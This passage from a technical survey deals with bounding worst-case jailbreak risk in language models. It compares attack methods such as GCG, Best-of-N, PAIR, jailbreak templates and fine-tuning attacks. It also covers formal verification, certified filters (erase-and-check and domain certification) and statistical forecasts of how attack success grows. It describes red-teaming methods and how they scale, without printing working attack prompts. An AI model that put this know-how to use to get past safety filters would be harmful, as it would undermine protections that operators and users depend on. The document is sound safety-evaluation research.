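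Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate in most of these cases, but it does not give an upper bound. The original Llama 3 8B is a counterexample, since a text attack scored 0.75 and the best tampering attack only 0.71. The UK institute's attack produced five more counterexamples. A few fine-tuning steps may not bring out everything the best prompt could. Allowing unlimited changes to the weights would remove that problem, but someone could train almost any behavior into the model, so the maximum would again be too high to be useful.

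The 64 out of 65 result also compares fine-tuning with the best text attack found, which may be weaker than the strongest possible one. GCG used at most 25,600 forward passes here, about a tenth of the evaluations in a standard run, so a longer search might have beaten fine-tuning on more models. The 65 models are not independent tests, because they share one base model and most are checkpoints from the same few training runs.

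Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmful requests on nine versions of Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on all but one, a version trained to comply with any request. But it did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that uses several turns of conversation. A fine-tuning result may therefore be too low, even as an estimate, for a system that allows conversations.

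## Can the worst case be bounded by proof?

Researchers have proved upper bounds on the worst case for small text classifiers, and some of these bounds are nearly exact. The same methods become too slow, or their bounds too loose, on models still far smaller than a modern language model. Other researchers therefore add a component to the system that makes a guarantee easier to prove. These guarantees work with much larger models but cover a narrower property than harmlessness.

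### Closing the gap from both sides

Solvers for hard optimization problems often use branch and bound, which tracks the value of the best solution found so far and an upper bound on the value of any solution not yet ruled out.

Suppose a search has found a prompt with a harm probability of 0.35. The solver divides the prompt set into regions, for example by the first token of the suffix, and uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound for each region. If a region's upper bound is 0.30, none of its prompts can exceed 0.35, so the solver drops the region without testing any of them. If another region's upper bound is 0.90, it may contain a much worse prompt, or the relaxation may just be loose. The solver splits this region and computes a bound for each part. The new bounds are usually lower, because the relaxation is more accurate on a smaller region. If they are 0.50 and 0.33, the solver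 drops the second part and searches the first, where it might find a prompt with a harm probability of 0.42.

| Stage | Best prompt found | Highest upper bound still in play |
|---|---|---|
| First bounds | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| After the split | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| After searching the remaining part | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The worst case must now lie between 0.42 and 0.50. The solver can stop here or keep splitting until the two numbers are as close as the user wants. Jailbreak tests usually report only the lower number.

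*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies this method to neural networks. It computes a minimum rather than a maximum, so any tested input gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. Verifiers usually answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any permitted input pushes an output above a limit. A verifier can show that none does by ruling out every region, without finding the worst input.

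### Bounding a network's output

Interval bound propagation takes less compute than any other way to bound a region. It starts with a range for each input number and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. For example, if a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 3, then 2a − b is between −3 and 2.

The ranges are always valid, but they don't capture how quantities depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons both compute ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other, the result is always 0. Interval propagation uses only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

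Such errors grow quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports the effect of replacing tighter bounds with intervals in parts of three image classifiers to save memory. The final bounds hardly changed for the network with two layers, but they moved by up to 6 with four layers and by almost 800 with six.

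Tighter methods bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. When the verifier subtracts one neuron from the other, the x/2 terms cancel, so the difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Branching removes the remaining error by treating negative and positive x separately. Both neurons output 0 if x is negative and x if it is positive, so the difference is exactly 0 either way. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024, combines line bounds with branching and tunes the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

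The lines are one example of a convex relaxation. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes another, in which the verifier replaces every activation function with a convex region and solves the resulting linear program. A Lagrangian relaxation drops a constraint and charges a price for violating it. To maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, choose any price c ≥ 0 and maximize

f(x) − c·g(x)

over all x, including those that break the constraint. For any permitted x, the term −c·g(x) is zero or positive, so the new maximum is at least as high as the original one. Every price therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the solver looks for the price that gives the lowest. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) builds bounds of this family into branch and bound. α,β-CROWN uses such prices to account for its splits, which lets it bound thousands of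 regions at once on a graphics processor.

No known verification method is fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU neurons. A verifier may have to check two cases for each neuron whose input could be positive or negative, so 50 such neurons can produce up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. Even so, Katz and colleagues' solver verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. In practice, the user has to choose between a verifier that may take exponentially long and a faster one that sometimes returns "unknown" because its bounds are too loose to decide.

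### Text classifiers small enough to check

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, studied a case small enough to compare attack, proof and exhaustive search. They trained shallow networks to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbor on the keyboard. A sentence had at most about 1.4 million permitted variants, so the researchers could test them all. They also ran HotFlip, the gradient-guided ancestor of GCG. The table shows the share of sentences that each network labeled correctly:

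| Training | No typos | HotFlip's typos | Every permitted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| For verification | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The third row directly measures how much a search can miss. Typos could fool this network on 53.2% of all sentences, but HotFlip found such typos for only 4.1%, so it missed 92% of the vulnerable sentences. On the ordinary network, it missed 38%. Training against HotFlip made the network somewhat more robust, but mostly it made HotFlip worse at finding errors. A developer who trains a language model against an attack and then tests it with the same attack could likewise overestimate the model's robustness.

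The gap was much smaller when the attacker replaced words with synonyms, which allowed at most 5,136 variants. In that setting, the network trained against HotFlip scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% under exhaustive search.

To prove a bound without testing every variant, Huang and colleagues took the embeddings of all sentences with one typo, moved each to three times its distance from the original sentence's embedding, and drew the smallest convex region around the results. This relaxation contains the embedding of every sentence with up to three typos. Interval propagation then needed only two passes through the network per sentence. It certified about as many sentences as exhaustive search on the network trained for verification, but on the other networks its bounds were usually too loose to certify anything.

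Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, worked with prompt sets far too large to enumerate. The attacker could replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. The median review had 10^31 variants and the longest list had 10^271. A genetic algorithm searched for variants that fooled the classifier, while interval propagation tried to prove that none existed. The true accuracy over all variants lies between the two figures in each row, which are for a convolutional network:

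| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| For verification | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network trained for verification, the attack and the proof together determine the worst-case accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points. The proof took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack took more than three hours. For the network trained with random substitutions, the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A stronger attack might have lowered the upper bound, or a tighter proof might have raised the lower bound.

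Tight bounds thus depended on training the network to have them, which lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that write text, such as translation systems.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, certified a larger classifier, BERT, against synonym substitutions without analyzing its internal workings. Their method, called randomized smoothing, uses BERT to classify many randomly reworded copies of a sentence and takes a majority vote. Changing a few words of the original sentence has a limited effect on the mix of reworded copies, so a large enough majority cannot flip. The certificate covers only the vote, and BERT on its own could still make mistakes that the vote avoids.

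### How large a transformer can be verified?

Transformers are harder to bound than these simpler classifiers, mainly because of attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that an attention score multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores the constraint that they add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.3. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, so the second can be at most 0.4 and the first is always the largest.

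*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly. If each score is known only to lie within a range, the output is largest or smallest when every score is at one end of its range. With K tokens there are 2^K such combinations, but only K + 1 of them need checking. On small attention models that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, this method raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% when every pixel could change slightly. With all ten digits and the same size of change, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

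They also proved that no method can get tighter bounds from the score ranges alone, so improving them requires tracking how the scores depend on each other. This matters more for longer inputs. In their tests on synthetic attention problems, the share of certified cases fell from 18% with 4 tokens to zero with 32.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end verification of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the first the researchers know of at that size. They tested whether changing each number in the input embeddings by up to 0.002 could change the model's most likely next token. Their bounds ruled this out for 20 of 50 inputs, and for 45 when they considered only the 20 leading candidates for the next token. Neither result is a complete proof, because both rely on an error estimate that the researchers computed from samples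 and then doubled for safety.

A change of 0.002 is about 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbor. Each region therefore contains a single piece of text, and a bound over that region does not apply to other prompts. Regions large enough to include all 20-token suffixes would make the bounds much looser. Proving that the next token is stable also does not limit harm, which depends on all the answers the model might sample and on how a judge would grade them.

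For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified only where the second layer directs its attention. They succeeded in 41% of cases, although attacks failed to change this target in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies individual blocks of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, but its error bounds come partly from measurements on sample prompts, and it disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs. The Llama 3 8B model used in many of the jailbreak tests described earlier is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small.

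### Erase-and-check

An operator can prove something about a simpler part of the system instead of analyzing the language model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe before they reach the model.

A filter alone is easy to fool. When Kumar and colleagues ran GCG on a filter built from DistilBERT, a small language model, suffixes of 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a maximum of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

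Write 1 for a prompt that is flagged and 0 for one that passes. For harmful requests P from any distribution, the theorem is

average of erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P), for every suffix α of at most d tokens.

If the suffix α has at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so erase-and-check catches P + α whenever the filter catches P. This guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix.

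To compute the guarantee, the tester only has to run the filter on ordinary harmful requests. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 requests, and the DistilBERT filter caught all 120 of its test requests. Because these are samples, the 95% confidence interval for the DistilBERT filter's catch rate on new requests of the same kind extends down to 97%. If the operator blocks every flagged prompt, no suffix of up to d tokens can get the model to answer a request that the filter reliably catches, so the worst case for that request over those suffixes has a true upper bound of zero.

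The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows as follows:

| Permitted additions | Growth in the number of checks |
|---|---|
| One block at the end | d |
| One block anywhere | n × d |
| Up to k blocks anywhere | (n × d)^k |
| Single tokens anywhere | n^d |

The first two are practical. With DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt took 0.3 seconds, and about 98% of safe prompts still passed. Checking for 6 scattered tokens took 28 seconds. If an attacker scattered 20 tokens through a 30-token request, there would be about 47 trillion ways to choose which 20 to remove. More checks also mean more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake, and the Llama 2 filter rejected more safe prompts as the number of checks grew.

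The guarantee covers only whether the filter detects harmful requests padded with extra tokens. It does not limit how harmful the model's answers can be when a prompt passes the filter. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over a conversation, the original request may not appear among the shortened versions, in which case the theorem does not apply. Even a typed suffix can fall outside the guarantee if its first letters merge with the last word of the request into a single token, because removing that token also removes part of the request.

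### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead bound the system's output, and their bound holds for every possible prompt. They consider services with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot, and try to limit answers on other topics. Their basic unit is the atomic certificate. A system M has one for a particular answer y if

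M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x,

where M(y | x) is the probability that the system gives exactly the answer y to x.

The method, called VALID, uses two models. The main model L writes a candidate answer. The guide model G, which is much smaller and trained only on text from the permitted domain, computes how likely it would be to write the same answer. The guide never sees the prompt, so an attacker can't manipulate its estimate for a given answer. The system returns a candidate of N tokens only if

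L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where the operator chooses k. If the candidate fails, the system tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

The certificate follows directly. On any one try, the chance of drawing y is L(y | x). If this exceeds 2^(kN) · G(y), the system rejects y and never returns it. Otherwise the chance of returning y on that try is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding up the T tries gives

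M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds against any jailbreak. If an attacker makes the main model too likely to give an off-topic answer, the system rejects that answer.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of about 1/1,000, or 2^(−10). Each token then multiplies the bound by 2^(5−10), or 1/32. The bound is about 10^(−30) for a 20-token answer, but about 1/1,000 for a two-token answer.

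Short harmful outputs are therefore hard to exclude, and many of them are also normal answers in the permitted domain. A medical guide model has to assign "Yes" a high probability. If that probability is 0.2, the bound is 32 × 0.2 = 6.4, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet "Yes" could be a dangerous reply to a question about mixing two drugs. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a good answer about tax reports and a bad one about showering. The guide assigns the answer the same probability in both cases because it doesn't use the prompt.

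They tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of good answers on the permitted topic. With that k, 95% of the off-topic answers in each test had bounds below 10^(−10). The medical system used Llama 3 8B as its main model and a guide with 184 million parameters.

Lowering k tightens the bounds but makes the system reject more legitimate answers. With every off-topic test answer bounded at 10^(−5), the medical system rejected 15% of legitimate answers. On a medical benchmark, the main model alone scored 73.4%. When the researchers counted a question as correct only if the system would also have accepted the right answer, the score fell to 66.7% with a required bound of 10^(−5) and to 47.7% with 10^(−10). Allowing more tries recovers some of these answers but raises the bound in proportion.

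Each of these bounds covers one exact answer, but the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year. If each off-topic answer has a probability of at most 10^(−9) per request, any particular one should appear less than once a year on average, but a thousand of them could together appear up to 315 times. The same dangerous instructions can be worded in far more than a thousand ways.

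In principle, we could add up the certificates for all harmful answers of N tokens. The total is at most T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide writes any harmful answer of that length. In the medical test, a k of 5.35 best separated the two kinds of answers. For 100-token answers, 2^(kN) is then about 10^161, so the bound is useful only if the guide writes harmful answers less than once in 10^161 attempts. This may well be true of a small model trained only on medical abstracts, but no test could confirm it. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and certify only a finite list of off-topic answers.

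### Should developers have to prove an upper bound?

Emde and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio, who called in 2024 for upper bounds on harmful behavior. That year, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others proposed a research program called guaranteed safe AI, in which developers would supply a model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification according to that model.

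The main argument for this requirement is that some harms are too severe to learn about from the first successful attack. A failed search is weak evidence of safety if a better one may appear next year, as the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked illustrate. A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Requiring a proof would also make developers show that a system is safe enough before release, instead of waiting for outsiders to show that it is not.

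The main objection is that nobody can specify harm precisely enough to prove its absence. A verifier needs a rule that a computer can apply to every possible answer, but whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful depends on who reads it, what else they know and what they do next. If the specification relies on a judge model, the judge's mistakes carry over into the proof. Those mistakes matter more than in a jailbreak test, where a person can read the answer that the judge flagged. Nobody can read every answer that a proof covers, and an attacker needs only one harmful answer that the specification wrongly classes as harmless.

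The methods in this section all avoid the problem by proving simpler properties, none of which defines harm. The text classifiers only have to keep the same label, erase-and-check only has to flag what its filter would flag anyway, and VALID only has to stay close to a guide model.

An imprecise specification can still be useful if it errs on the side of strictness. A rule that an assistant may never send money without a person's approval is easy to check and blocks a whole class of harms, along with some harmless payments. Domain certification is strict in the same way, because it restricts nearly everything off topic in order to restrict the harmful part. That is acceptable for a medical chatbot but not for a general-purpose assistant, whose users expect it to discuss almost anything. A guide model trained on such a broad domain would also assign high probability to many harmful answers.

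## Can statistics estimate what search has missed?

Statistical methods can estimate how often a model produces harm when prompts come from a known source, even if the harm is too rare to appear in testing. They can't put a bound on the worst case, because a sample carries almost no information about prompts that the source rarely or never produces. Researchers have also forecast how successful an attack would be with more attempts, but those forecasts apply only to the kind of attack that produced the data.

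### Rates and maximums

Suppose every prompt in the prompt set produces harm either always or never, and one prompt in a billion always does. A tester who draws a million prompts at random will miss all the harmful ones with probability

(1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999.

After a million harmless results, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of harmful prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000,000), or about three in a million. The true share is far lower, so the limit is correct. But the worst case is 1, and the test provides no evidence of this.

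A tiny share can also be a huge number of prompts. One in a billion of the 10^100 possible 20-token suffixes is 10^91 suffixes. An attacker who searches instead of drawing at random may find one quickly.

We can calculate how low the rate would have to be to limit the worst case. Let D(x) be the chance of drawing prompt x, and let r be the harm rate, which is the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all prompts. No single term can exceed the sum, so

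p(x) ≤ r / D(x).

If all 10^100 suffixes are equally likely, each suffix x has probability D(x) = 10^−100. To prove that no suffix has a harm probability above 0.5, a tester would have to show that the harm rate is below 5 × 10^−101, and no feasible sample is large enough for that.

The harm rate is still the right quantity for predicting how often ordinary users will see harmful answers, provided the tester's prompts resemble theirs.

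### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate output rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The methods had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton first ran about four billion prompts to learn the true rates and picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 model calls.

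One approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different source, Q, that produces the rare output more often. It then corrects for the change:

rate = average of h(x) · D(x)/Q(x), with x drawn from Q,

where h(x) is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. For example, if a single prompt produces the output, and its chance of being drawn is 10^−9 under D and 10^−3 under Q, each hit counts as 10^−6. About one draw in a thousand is a hit, so the average is 10^−9, as it should be.

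Wu and Hilton built Q in two ways. One used gradients to adjust the probabilities at each token position separately, and it did better on the smaller models. The other turned GCG into a random walk that could favor combinations of tokens. It did better on the larger models, probably because they depend more on how tokens interact.

The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The best such method splits the final activations from each random prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 prompts yield about four billion artificial activations, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

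In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But many estimates were exactly zero, which made the scoring formula undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would know in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that produced them. The method that pairs activations overestimated the rates, most of all for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method moves through activation space in stages and multiplies together the share of activations that passes each stage. For example, six stages that each pass a tenth of the activations give an estimate of 10^−6. This method's estimates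 were less biased but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it came first on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the activation-pairing method did better.

The zeros matter most for red-teaming. An importance sampler has to find harmful prompts before it can weight them, so it fails whenever the search fails. Activation methods could in principle avoid this. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the outputs behave like random numbers, so it is easy to estimate how often a random input would produce it.

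Wu and Hilton also suggest a source broad enough to give every possible deployment prompt some probability. By the inequality above, putting an upper limit on the worst case would then require precisely estimating a rate as small as the probability of drawing the least likely prompt. The methods tested so far reach rates only as low as one in a billion, for a single output token.

Importance sampling can also estimate how likely a given prompt is to produce a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from an altered, unsafe version of the model and weights them to match the original. It reports estimating harm probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

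### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, the highest harm probability among n random prompts, from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the harm probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
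4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which the line is straight. If Q(n) is the forecast for n prompts, the line is equivalent to

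−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

where the fit determines the positive numbers c and k.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a harm probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest harm probability should be about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts, 0.017 among 100,000, and 0.065 among a million.

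To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum. In most tests, the harm probability was the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence.

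The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical model was off by an average of 2.4 orders. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, the average error was 0.17 on the probability scale.

Even a perfect forecast would cover only prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from one distribution, and note that real attackers may adapt to the model. For example, a language model asked to write harmful requests would almost never produce a GCG suffix. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause extreme resource use in 12 models, and its estimates vary substantially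 with the source of the prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that Jones and colleagues' method can forecast its risk more accurately, but the forecast would still depend on the source of the prompts.

We also can't estimate the worst case by letting n grow without limit. The right-hand side of the formula then shrinks to zero, so the forecast approaches 1 for every model, even one whose true worst case is 0.3.

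### Success over repeated attempts

Best-of-N, the attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request, offers another way to extrapolate. In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that the attack success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law,

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b).

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. For text attacks, forecasts of the rate at 10,000 attempts based on the first 1,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

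If every request were equally hard, the share still unbroken after N attempts on each would fall exponentially, as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success per attempt. Real requests vary in difficulty, so progress slows as the easy ones are broken and the hard ones remain. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a beta distribution across requests. The unbroken share then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should be unbroken after 1,000.

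Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations did worse than another attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. The researchers warn that the fitted numbers describe a particular set of requests and may not apply to another.

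Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and proposes a model borrowed from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. The harm probability of one altered request is

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T)).

In this formula, α is a barrier that stays the same for all versions of a request, η is an extra barrier that varies randomly between versions, and T is the sampling temperature. If α is 2 and T is 1, a version with η = 3 has a harm probability of e^−5, or 0.7%, and a version with η = 0.5 has a harm probability of e^−2.5, or 8%. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of the logarithm of the rate that governs η, and the correlation between α and that logarithm.

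In this model, the exponent of the supposed power law keeps changing. Biroli measured it at about 0.1 at two attempts and above 2 after several hundred. The model also forecast better than Feng and colleagues' formula. Fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2, while the formula was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another.

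Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that prompt injection can change the growth in success from slow and polynomial to exponential. Biroli argues that such a change can appear simply because a test contains a limited number of requests. Suppose a test has three requests, with success chances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per attempt:

| Attempts | Average share still unbroken |
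|---|---|
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% |

The share falls slowly at first, then drops by a factor of about 8,000 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. It drops because only the hardest request is left, and the chance of surviving N attempts on a single request falls exponentially with N, not because the model has changed. Adding an even harder request would delay the drop. Biroli tested random subsets drawn from 400 requests and found that the drop came later in larger subsets. Biroli did not test prompt injection, so Halder and colleagues could still be right about a real change there.

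The trap model is also a limited measure of harm. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's input embeddings instead of altering text. In an audit, humans agreed with only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" labels, although the forecasts were about as accurate with stricter labels.

### Risk against computation

Counting attempts treats all attacks as equally expensive. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead plotted the attack success rate against the number of arithmetic operations used. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each answer, and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made disguises. These are the success rates after ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests:

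| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on the 7B Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5B model, but JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much. Someone who used only GCG would therefore conclude that the larger model was much safer. The difference between the attacks supports the earlier suspicion that GCG's falling success on larger models partly reflects a harder search. The extra safety training on Qwen3 also affected attacks differently, making PAIR less successful and GCG more successful.

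GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates per step, about one two-hundredth of its standard budget, so these curves show only the beginning of a GCG search. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* likewise reports that attacks based on rewriting prompts use computation more efficiently than optimization-based attacks do. It fits success rates with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Each attack's curve can level off at a different success rate, so the level for one attack does not establish the model's limit.

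### Harm behind a refusal

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of harm that remains when a model's most likely answer is a refusal. They built a tree of likely answers, similar to Nazeri and colleagues', keeping at most two tokens at each of eight steps. They then had a judge label the resulting fragments and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones to get a total they call "harmful reachability".

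All four models they tested refused all 100 original requests under greedy decoding. Kapoor and colleagues then rewrote each request with 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest reachability found:

| Model | Original request | Highest with templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |

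On the original requests, Mistral looked about 50 times as dangerous as the Qwen models, but with the templates, the Qwen models looked more dangerous. Harm on ordinary prompts therefore poorly predicted the maximum harm, even across only 18 templates.

The judge sees only eight tokens, so the measure, like GCG's surrogate loss, can be wrong about an answer that starts agreeably but turns out harmless. Reachability still predicted full answers fairly well. When Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different judge score them, the rank correlation between those scores and reachability was between 0.53 and 0.73.

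The templates also show the limits of a statistical ceiling. Under Biroli's formula, no altered version of a request can have a harm probability above e^(−α). For Qwen2.5 7B, the average α is 2.14, which implies a ceiling of about 0.12 for a typical request. The templates reached 0.907 on the same model. The two studies used different requests and judges, but such a large difference suggests the ceiling applies only to the random alterations used to estimate it.

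### Does a flat curve mean that the worst case is near?

A search's best result often stops improving long before it reaches the worst case. Suppose a search draws prompts independently and keeps the highest score, with no ties. The best of 2,000 prompts is as likely to be in the first 1,000 as in the second, so doubling the search from 1,000 prompts has a 50% chance of not improving the best score. This holds however far that score is from the maximum. A local search can go even longer with little improvement, as in the checkpoint experiments on SecAlign, where extra GCG steps barely helped.

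A success-rate curve can also level off because of how success is measured. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the attack on a request stopped once an automated grader flagged an answer as a successful jailbreak. Humans later rejected some of these answers and counted the requests as failures, although the attack had attempts left. This made the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off, which the researchers say "incorrectly suggests a performance limit".

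When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and tried them on Qwen3 8B, the success rate rose quickly and then leveled off at 15%. They attribute the limit to the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of Qwen3 8B, but the curve doesn't show how much each contributes, and they did not report a direct attack on Qwen3 8B. A different attack, PAIR, reached a 98% success rate on the smaller Qwen3 4B.

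A better check is to run a different search and see whether it finds the same jailbreaks. Kapoor and colleagues did this with TAP, an attack in which a language model writes several versions of a request and develops the most promising. One search ranked the versions by a judge's rating of the answers, and the other by harmful reachability. Of 120 paired runs on Qwen2.5 7B, both searches succeeded in 24, only the search using the judge's rating in 16, only the search using harmful reachability in 22, and neither in 58.

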